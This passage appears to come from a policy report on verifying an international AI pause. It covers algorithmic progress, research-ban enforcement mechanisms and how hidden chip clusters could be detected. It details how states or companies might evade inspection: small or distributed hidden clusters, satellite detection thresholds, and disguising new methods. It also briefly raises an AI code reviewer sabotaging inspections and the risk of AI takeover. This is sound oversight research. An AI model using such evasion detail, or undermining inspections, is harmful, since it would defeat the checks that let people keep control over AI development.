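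A rival government, much like METR's readers, would see a conclusion but little of the evidence. It might accept the conclusion if it supplied some of the evaluators, as under the MIRI draft's rule that both American and Chinese inspectors attend monitored runs. But a state that would let foreign inspectors count its chips might still refuse to let them work inside its leading AI company.

### Unexplained gains under a halt

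A pacing agreement lets models improve, so a higher score is not suspicious in itself. Anthropic's best internal score rose by 10.5 points between August and November 2026, which would have taken nine months at the earlier rate that Epoch AI measured. Inspectors enforcing the agreement would have to decide whether lawful research could explain the faster rise. Under a halt, they would expect scores to stay nearly level, so a rise of that size would need an explanation.

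A model's test scores could rise for several reasons that would not violate the MIRI draft. Users might have found a better way to prompt the model or given it more computation for each answer. The developer might have done a small amount of permitted post-training. The test questions might have leaked into the training data, which would raise the score without adding much ability. But the gain could also come from a secret training run or banned research.

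Inspectors could narrow down the cause by repeating the test with new questions and a fixed amount of computation per answer. They could then compare the model's fingerprint with the one on record. If the weights had not changed, the improvement must have come from how people used the model, which the draft permits. Otherwise, the developer would have to account for the training.

OpenAI's published losses show how hard it can be for outsiders to interpret a jump. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the models' loss, which is the logarithm of their perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Loss was measured on a fixed set of test data, but Cotra and colleagues still wanted more data to interpret the sevenfold acceleration. According to 机器之心,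 METR also found that scores on the capability index had not accelerated as much. Inspectors who relied on loss alone could therefore mistake a change in pretraining for an equally large gain in ability.

A gain is also useful as evidence only if someone outside the project can observe it. Anthropic had an internal model in August 2026 with nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, and published the figure in December. A government breaking a treaty would have much stronger reasons to keep its model secret, and might never sell access to it or submit it for testing. Scores are therefore more likely to reveal a violation by a company seeking customers than by a state seeking a hidden advantage. A suspicious score could justify a challenge inspection, but inspectors would still have to find the chips or researchers responsible.

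## Algorithmic progress and the verification of research bans

Better algorithms and better training data make any fixed limit on training compute less effective. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts both as algorithmic progress. The parties to an agreement can respond by repeatedly lowering the limit or by restricting the research behind these improvements. If they restrict research, inspectors have to check what people are investigating as well as how chips are being used.

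### How quickly a fixed limit erodes

The common estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study of 230 models whose first author was Anson Ho. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the figure at about six. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining results from 38 benchmarks, and then used this relation:

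capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues separated the two using three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

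To hold capability constant, the parties would have to divide their limit by this factor every year. The table starts from a ban at 10^24 FLOP. Its last column shows how long a run at the new limit would take on 16 H100s operating at half their 16-bit speed. Under the MIRI draft, 16 H100s is the most an owner may keep undeclared.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Limit after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
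|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 FLOP | 4 years |
| Threefold (2024 estimate) | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 54 days |
| Sixfold (2025 estimate) | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 7 days |

If the parties divided the limit by six each year to offset algorithmic progress, it would fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22, the MIRI draft's reporting level, in about two years and seven months. If they left it at 10^24, a lawful training run three years later could produce a model as capable as one that would have taken 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

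The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50, mainly because the LLaMA generations give different values of k. LLaMA 2 alone implies a fourfold yearly fall and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold one. They distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they got a ninefold fall.

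The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much higher rate for reproducing a capability that someone else has already reached, as many violators would try to do. An objector replies that the method includes models such as Grok 3, whose developers are thought to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient training, and that later models look very efficient by comparison. The objector expects that excluding models like Grok 3 would give a result similar to earlier estimates.

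A high cap may not restrict anyone even before algorithmic progress erodes it. Kaplan's figures put most of the 2026 Claude models far below Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the discussion that backslashN began, guesses that the stronger Claude Fable 5.0 might have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, also within the cap. He thinks new methods have since cut the compute needed to repeat it to about 10^26. He also guesses that Anthropic's next large pre-training run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, the cap would not restrict Anthropic until that run, and by then models well beyond those of 2025 would already be in use.

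### The argument for restricting research

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a durable halt has to restrict research as well as compute. The argument depends on five claims:

1. Algorithms would keep improving even if an agreement stopped the growth of training compute.
2. The parties could not keep lowering the limit in response, because the forbidden runs would eventually fit on clusters too small to find.
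3. A shortage of compute would not stop the research by itself.
4. Governments could restrict the research and check compliance well enough to slow it substantially.
5. The danger of superintelligence is great enough to justify the cost to science and privacy.

Someone who rejects the last claim could accept all the others and still oppose a ban. MIRI accepts that claim, but a government that worries mainly about cyberattacks or unemployment would find the same restrictions much harder to justify.

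### Progress when training compute stops growing

Algorithms have improved while developers were also using far more compute each year, so past rates of improvement may not continue under a cap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the sources of these gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier researchers had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested made the model less than ten times more efficient. They estimate that other improvements, which they did not test, would multiply that gain by less than ten.

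The total at small scales is therefore below a hundredfold in eleven years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. If that rate applied to a ban with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the parties would have to lower the threshold only to about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP after three years.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gains to two changes that help more as training runs grow. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, and they corrected how they divided compute between model size and training data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports the study's estimates of the transformer's advantage as about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas may therefore have come from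 training larger transformers, and a cap would stop that growth in size.

This is the best reason to doubt that a cap would erode as fast as the headline estimates imply, but it is not conclusive. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for larger runs are extrapolations. A run of 10^24 FLOP is far larger than any run in the experiments, and new methods could help a great deal at that size. The study is also about pre-training, and many of the recent gains came after that stage.

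*Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes much less to the transformer, about a fifth of the gains over nine years. This disagreement affects what a research ban has to prevent. If progress comes from many small improvements, a few that escape the ban will do little harm, but inspectors have to watch a great many people. If it depends on rare breakthroughs, a limit might hold for years and then fail because of one secret discovery.

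### Research with very little compute

A government might hope to limit the compute available for experiments instead of banning research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 improvements to pre-training that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computation used for experiments in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave enough information.

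About half of the innovations would still have been possible under a cap of 8 H100s, or under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Scher estimates that training GPT-2 took around 10^21 FLOP, which 8 H100s could perform in three days. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a day of computing on one H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI computing power at about 20 million H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8 H100s.

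Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount used has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used has roughly doubled each year. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Under the MIRI draft, a laboratory would have to declare that many chips, so a cap might restrict research much more by then.

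The published papers also leave out failed experiments, earlier research that each idea depended on, and much of the later work needed to confirm that the idea was useful in large models. Barnett's totals are therefore lower than the compute the field used. They could still be higher than what a determined researcher would need, since the original researchers had little reason to save compute. Under a cap, people would stop unpromising experiments earlier and look for ideas that take little compute to test. Barnett did not study post-training or the private methods of the leading companies.

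The findings of Gundlach and colleagues make small experiments look less useful, because they may not show which ideas matter. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25, which a researcher with 8 chips might discard. Scher also cites practitioners who report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in larger ones. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted by the news site Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says developers want to be sure that their algorithms are right before they commit to a long pre-training run.

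The need for larger tests would make a secret project easier to detect if it were trying to compete with frontier models. It would help less against a project that plans to train its final model on a small hidden cluster. Developers who can perform only 10^23 FLOP in secret don't need to know how a method behaves at 10^26 FLOP, and they can test it close to the scale at which they will use it.

Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate the effect of a looser restriction in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. If companies used no more than 15% of their compute for capabilities research from January 2027, they think an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would come about a year later. They call the estimate rough and think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. Each company would log every job on its chips, and an independent auditor would check the records.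 On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of this audit would not hold up against companies trying to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to enforce a 15% share at a company with a million chips, but the audit would not help find a laboratory with 8 unreported chips.

### What a research ban would cost

Barnett accepts that slowing algorithmic research would delay benefits as well as risks. The loss could extend well beyond AI companies, because the people who improve AI often work on general problems. His list of 36 innovations includes AdamW, a widely used procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, and FlashAttention, which performs an existing calculation more efficiently. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any computation to develop, and some of these produced the same mathematical result faster or with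 less memory.

Such cases make a boundary hard to draw. A ban that exempted ordinary software engineering would leave many useful improvements legal, while one that covered those improvements would require supervising programmers who make code run faster on AI chips. Scher leaves the definition to others and studies only how governments could enforce one. He distinguishes controlled research, which inspectors monitor, from banned research, which nobody may do. A wide controlled category could include borderline work without forbidding it, but it would put more people under observation.

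Estimates of how many people would need monitoring range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. He warns that governments could use the monitoring for political repression, to suppress legitimate research or to steal secrets, and that even well-meaning officials could disrupt research that the agreement permits. These risks depend on the method. A confidential whistleblower hotline threatens almost nobody's privacy, but software that records everything on a researcher's computer needs strict controls on who can see the data.

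Governments could also do the opposite and require researchers to publish. Larsen and Dean suggest several longer-term arrangements, including Plan A. The commenter backslashN describes it as letting developers share their algorithms safely, because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them, so no one would have to police ideas. But better algorithms would make smaller clusters sufficient, and publication would give those algorithms to violators too. Another commenter in that discussion, 2001zhaozhao, thinks Kaplan's figures show that covert projects are easier than the plan assumed, so a pause under it could not last as long.

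### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a state running a secret programme with its own data centres, a known AI company continuing forbidden work alongside its legal business, and a small group of academics carrying on for ideological reasons. He expects the academics to make slow progress unless they find a completely new approach. He groups 28 mechanisms that could help against these violators and ranks the mechanisms in each group by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks.

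| Target | Mechanisms, highest priority first |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations (12) | Code review by AI; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; monitoring of chip design tools; monitoring of chip factories; signed statements from several employees; advance registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained capability gains; controlled workplaces |
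| Declared chips (5) | Review of training for new methods; monitoring of what models are asked to do; review of training data; classification of all chip activity; chips that run only approved models |
| Spread of knowledge and models (3) | Preventing the development of AI able to do AI research; preventing its spread; protecting existing algorithms and data |

Leaders' orders, education and the three measures against the spread of knowledge and models are not verification in the usual sense. Scher includes them because they make violations less likely and so give the other parties more confidence.

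He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects. An agreement could offer informants anonymity, money, and asylum for themselves and their families. The payments could be modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, but they would have less to find than in a search for a nuclear programme, because data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research that take up noticeable space.

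Scher prefers automated checks inside declared organisations. An AI reviewer could read all of a company's code and experiment records and tell inspectors only whether it had found a forbidden method, so the company's other secrets would stay private. Inspectors would have to make sure that the reviewer had seen all the code, that the company could not trick it, and that it was not sabotaging the inspection. Resident auditors avoid some of these technical problems but see more of the company's secrets. American nuclear power plants have had full-time government inspectors on site since 1978.

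Several mechanisms for verifying a research ban provide only weak evidence. Five employees from different departments could sign a statement that they know of no forbidden research, but a skilled violator would choose people who knew nothing or were willing to lie. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable screening tools. Tests for unexplained capability gains can produce false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of AI progress, their method usually detected it within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. They recommend using the method only to decide what to investigate further.

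Governments could introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements without much new technology. Checks on how people use chips need the most development. No one yet has a practical way to prove to an outside inspector exactly which data went into a model, or that a company applies its monitoring to every conversation with its models. Inspectors might be able to tell training from inference by a chip's power use and memory traffic, but a realistic ban would forbid some experiments and allow others that look the same from outside.

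Legal penalties might reduce banned research more than any inspection would. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, effort on it would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, because most companies, investors and researchers obey the law. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

### Reviewing declared training for new methods

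Research on a hidden cluster is most valuable if its results can be used on a much larger one. Scher would try to prevent this by having reviewers compare the code of training runs on monitored chips with methods known before the ban. If they found code that was both new and relevant to frontier AI, inspectors would stop the run and investigate where the idea came from. A secret group that discovered a better training method could then use it only on its own hidden chips.

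The benefit of reviewing code depends on how much computing those chips can do compared with a lawful run. Suppose the method makes training ten times more efficient and the group has 16 H100s, which could perform about 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days at half speed. The new method would let them match an ordinary run of 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A declared run at the legal limit that used the same method could match 10^25 FLOP under a ban at 10^24, about 16 times as much as the group's chips. Under a cap of 10^27, it could match 10^28 FLOP, about 16,000 times as much. Reviewing code therefore removes more of the reward for secret research when the agreement allows large runs.

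A state with 10,000 hidden H100s would lose much less. It could far exceed 10^24 FLOP on its own chips, so it would have little reason to bring a discovery to a site with that limit.

Reviewers would need a record of the methods that existed when the agreement began, including those that companies have never published. Otherwise a developer could present a new discovery as an old trade secret. A violator could also leave the declared code unchanged and improve the data, for example with text written by a hidden, more capable model. Scher suggests restricting the amount of AI-generated data, the models that may produce it or the subjects it covers. He acknowledges that improvements in data would be hard for inspectors to detect. The review works best against new algorithms because they have to appear somewhere in the code.

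### When AI systems do the research

A research ban is easier to check while progress depends on a limited number of experts, who can report their employers. Scher points out that a secret project now needs both experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems can do the research. A state could then run a programme with fewer people who might reveal it.

By late 2026, AI systems did a substantial share of the routine work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Inventing new methods was harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars'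 worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. A covert project that needed original ideas would probably still have needed to employ people to come up with them.

METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI assistance with research had probably caused most of the increase. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, offers another explanation. It finds that on Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company accelerated only once, so Anthropic may have gained later from the same kind of large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, the speedup is weaker evidence of how well a hidden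 project could replace its researchers with AI.

Shortages of compute also limit what automated researchers can do. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments still need chips. Some methods work only at large scale, but Davidson thinks this is probably not a significant obstacle to AI-driven research inside AI companies. His argument concerns companies that can test ideas on large clusters, which a hidden laboratory could not do. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research.

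Automation would also require inspectors to prevent declared models from doing forbidden research for their users and to find any copies running elsewhere. Intensively monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. But models are easy to copy, and small ones can run on ordinary consumer hardware.

Scher therefore suggests preventing developers from building models that are good at AI research. For example, an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of training data and require models to score low on tests of research ability. Such a rule would cost a great deal, since programming is one of the main commercial uses of AI. As with any capability limit, testers could not prove that a model lacked the forbidden ability. The rule would also come too late for existing models.

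### How long a cap could last without a ban

A cap without research restrictions can work for a limited time. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, regulators who wanted to hold capability constant would have to lower the cap from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP over about 6.3 years, and to 10^22 over about another 4.2 years. At a sixfold rate, these periods would shrink to about 3.9 and 2.6 years. If efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results suggest, the reduction from 10^24 to 10^22 alone would take about 11 years.

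A few years would be enough for some purposes. Larsen and Dean want to use the year they expect to gain to prepare a stronger agreement, and a temporary cap on training could serve the same purpose without the burden of policing research. An agreement meant to last for decades needs either very slow algorithmic progress or some way to restrain it.

The restraint would not have to be complete. If governments cut research effort to a tenth, the upper end of Scher's guess, and progress slowed in proportion from its sixfold yearly rate, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 would take about 26 years. Progress might slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. AI systems on a hidden cluster, which the threat of prison would not deter, could also replace much of the human effort that the law had removed.

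## Finding hidden chips as the limit falls

A hidden cluster can break a limit on training only if it has enough chips to finish the forbidden run before anyone finds it. The lower the limit, the fewer chips it needs. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. The time rises in proportion to the limit and falls in proportion to the number of chips:

days to reach the limit ≈ 29 × (limit ÷ 10^24 FLOP) × (1,000 ÷ number of H100s)

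| Number of H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 293 days | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 293 days |

Using 8-bit numbers would halve every training time in the table. A violator willing to train for a year would need about 80,000 H100s to break a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but only about 80 to break a ban at 10^24. The larger number of chips would draw about 80 megawatts, while the smaller would fit in a shipping container, and inspectors would have to find every such container to be sure nobody had broken the lower limit.

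### What a site looks like from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well existing methods would detect undeclared sites of different sizes. The most useful clue is cooling, because chips give off a lot of heat and much of the equipment that removes it is visible from above.

| Site | Power | Cooling equipment | Comparison with other buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of its size |
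| 1,000 H100s | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor air-conditioning units | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is worth investigating. A site with 1,000 H100s would not stand out in this way. Photographs from aircraft show more detail than satellite images, but only of the outside of an ordinary-looking building.

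The evidence for a boundary at 10 megawatts comes mainly from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. These results don't establish where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the program starts to fail, or whether a better program would fail at the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single public analysis. With more effort, investigators might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to.

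The legal limit is on computation, but whether satellites might miss a site also depends on how much power it uses. As chips do more work per watt, a site below 10 megawatts can hold more computing power, so the amount of computing power that satellites might miss at a single site will grow even if the images and software stay the same.

Electricity records can also help find hidden data centres, which draw a steady load day and night, though smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. At 0.1 megawatts, a hidden cluster's power use would also look like that of millions of other American businesses.

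Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about the largest loads. They suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, for example, to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre. This could work for a short list of very large customers, but the draft's 20 challenge inspections per country each year would cover few of the thousands of buildings that draw a megawatt.

Infrared images could narrow the list, since a data centre in constant use may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that analysts could tell an AI data centre from any other kind by satellite. Someone would usually have to go inside, where the server racks would make the building's purpose obvious.

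### When the owner tries to hide a site

These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They are much less confident in this part of their analysis because it depends on what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining several methods, and there is little public evidence on that.

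How a search works also depends on who is hiding the chips. A government searching for a company's undeclared cluster can demand sales records, question suppliers and send in the police. If the government itself owns the cluster, other states cannot count on its help. They can photograph its territory from space without permission, but they need its consent to fly over it or read its electricity records. Scher and colleagues therefore plan two searches, one by each government within its own borders and one by the other parties to check the result. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the methods are technically feasible. They do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or whether legal and commercial objections would stop a search before technical limits did.

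Baker and colleagues expect satellite images, news reports and social media posts to be most useful when inspectors can visit the sites they point to. Records from suppliers of specialised data-centre components could also reveal sites. Inside declared data centres, inspectors could compare the building with its design documents, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants, to check that no hidden room contains an undeclared cluster.

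For smaller sites, Scher and colleagues rely more on sales records, investigations of the illegal chip trade, and payments to owners who hand over their chips. These methods depend less on what a building looks like, but the records have to be good enough to show that chips are missing.

### Accounting for the chips that already exist

Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, the unit used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so the number of physical chips may differ. Even a cluster within this bound could do a large training run, since a million H100s working together could reach 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

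Far fewer of the chips have a known location. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify data centres that hold about 15% of the 20.2 million, though it looked only for large ones. Inspectors with legal powers could quickly learn more from the biggest owners. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

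Even the 15.7 million is an estimate, because nobody tracked each chip. Epoch AI estimated total sales largely from the chip designers' revenue, then divided them among buyers using company statements and analysts' estimates. For example, it assigned Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. This method is reasonable for studying the industry, but an error of one per cent of the world total would be about 200,000 H100s, enough for two sites of 100,000. The sales figures also include chips that are not yet installed, because Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers to a server assembler, weeks or months before the chips start running in a data centre.

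Smuggling adds another error, because Epoch AI's ownership figures for China leave out smuggled chips, and the accounts probably attribute many of them to buyers elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total at about 3% of the world's stock. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The range for the total is wide mainly because Epoch AI had to estimate what share of smuggling comes to light, and it assumed between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%.

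C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, had the same difficulty. It searched six months of government records, counted only chips named in available documents and trade data, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

Treaty inspectors would have better evidence than outside researchers. Scher and colleagues want manufacturers and distributors to provide several years of sales records, which domestic authorities would compare with owners' declarations. Foreign inspectors might see only samples. They argue that even a secret government programme will probably have bought its chips at some point through a channel that investigators can trace. The records would be less helpful for chips that changed hands several times or that an owner reported as broken. The plan therefore includes buying broken chips and certifying their destruction.

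### Why the first count matters

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip into a monitored building, which would stop hidden sites from growing. They argue that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today. It could become feasible if the limit fell so far that simpler chips were enough to exceed it, but the factory would still be easier to find than the small clusters it supplied.

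A lower limit makes losses in transit more serious, because someone who needs 80 chips has to divert far fewer shipments than someone who needs 80,000. But tracking works on each chip separately, so unlike satellite surveillance, it doesn't suddenly fail below a certain cluster size.

Tracking new chips does not find those already hidden. If inspectors missed 1% of the existing stock, the missing chips could in principle perform 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours or 10^27 in about five months. Several years of new production might reduce them to a tiny share of the world's computing power, but they could still do the same amount of work. Scher and colleagues object to plans that monitor only new chips because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Unless research also slowed, better algorithms could make the hidden chips more dangerous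 before they wore out.

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to register the rest, down to clusters of 16 H100s. A few large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, so most chips would come under monitoring quickly even though most clusters would not.

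Each deadline is roughly the time the smallest cluster in that group would need to reach 10^24 FLOP at full speed, which is 1.2 days for 10,000 H100s, 11.7 days for 1,000 and 117 days for 100. Larger clusters in the same group could exceed the limit before their deadline. A cluster of 9,000 H100s could wait until day 10 to register, but at 40% utilisation it could reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than three days. Inspectors would have to find out what its chips had done before it registered.

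Scher and colleagues therefore want the work to begin before the treaty takes effect. In that period, governments would track clusters above 1,000 H100s at home, watch other countries' sites by satellite and share some locations voluntarily. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably did not exist when they wrote in 2025, but that governments may build them as they recognise AI's strategic importance. Each year of delay would also add to the chips inspectors have to count.

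### Training spread over many small sites

The table of chips and days gives the total number of chips in a run, which need not all be in one building. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a violator who spreads a run over many sites, each too small to require registration. The draft already forbade this by treating any chips networked to work together as a single cluster. But an inspector who found one small site might be unable to show that it belonged to a larger network.

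Developers normally train on chips with very fast connections, and MIRI had assumed that ordinary internet links would be too slow for a dangerous run. To check, a staff member reviewed the research on distributed training and built a simulator to predict how well chips connected over the internet could train large models. The study led MIRI to change its definition of a cluster that owners must register.

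The original definition used only processing speed and required registration above the equivalent of 16 H100s. The amended one also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. Some chips have more memory than others for the same speed. If a chip had the speed of an H100 but twice the memory, an owner could keep only eight of them without registering.

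MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model in this way and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. A violator would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians to visit each one. MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that this would stay secret, because the first count would leave few spare chips, one of the many workers might report it, and inspecting one site might lead to others.

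MIRI's figures support the claim that the memory limit makes the violation more expensive and conspicuous, but not MIRI's stronger claim that it closes the loophole. A determined state might accept twice the cost, and the much larger number of sites would probably be the greater obstacle. The estimates of cost and number of sites both come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to runs larger than anyone has attempted.

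The estimates also concern frontier-scale models. A violator who wanted only to exceed 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer chips and sites, so fewer people could report the project. A satellite search for large buildings would not find these sites, and inspectors would have to rely on their records of the chips.

### Which hidden sites could do serious harm

A site can be large enough to break the rule but too small to produce anything new. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would violate the MIRI ban after 29 days. It would need 117 days to match the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 and 146 days to match gpt-oss-120B, both of which anyone can download. Better training methods may since have made it possible to match those models with 10^24 FLOP, but a model trained with that much compute would still be far behind the strongest systems of late 2026, which may have used at least a hundred times as much.

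With the same methods, 1,000 H100s would take eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 10,000 would take about ten months. A secret project that trained a new model from scratch would therefore need roughly 10,000 H100s to approach that level within a year. That is also about the smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find reliably when nobody is hiding it. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold, about 3,300 H100s could reach that ability in the same time, and the site would be well below that size, drawing only about 3.3 megawatts.

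Small sites matter more if the violator starts from an existing model. A site with 100 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stage in less than eight months. If the violator downloaded or stole a much stronger model, the same amount of training might make it more capable than any model in lawful use. Inspectors therefore cannot safely ignore a site just because it is too small for a large pre-training run.

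Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the owner of 10,000 H100s would gain much less by hiding them, because they could train a model for eight years before exceeding the cap. Exceeding it within a year would take 80,000 H100s, which is close to the number that Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult to conceal.

A government concerned only with significant violations of a halt might focus on sites with several thousand H100s and accept missing some smaller breaches. It would still need to watch smaller clusters for further training of models that are already strong. Nobody can say with confidence how small a hidden site must be for inspectors to safely miss it.

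## What a halt still permits and what checking it costs

A halt can leave a great deal of AI computing lawful. The permitted floor is everything people may still do with AI chips under a halt, monitored or not. Under the MIRI draft, it includes running existing models, small training runs, larger runs with approval, some exempted projects and small groups of undeclared chips. Each permission preserves something useful, but most also give inspectors another lawful activity to distinguish from violations.

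### What stays lawful

Under a halt, people may go on using the models that exist when the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues argue that this permission preserves the benefits of current AI and gives countries a reason to join, since a country that accepts monitoring can keep using its chips. The permission also creates much of the inspectors' work at large sites, because they have to confirm that chips serving customers are not also training a new model.

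Inspectors would not have to judge what customers do with those models. Scher and colleagues did not think the models of 2025 required such checks, and they consider it much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI system than whether an old one is doing dangerous work, such as research on its successors. AI agents have since taken over some of the routine research at leading companies, so a halt that began now might also require inspectors to check what existing systems are doing.

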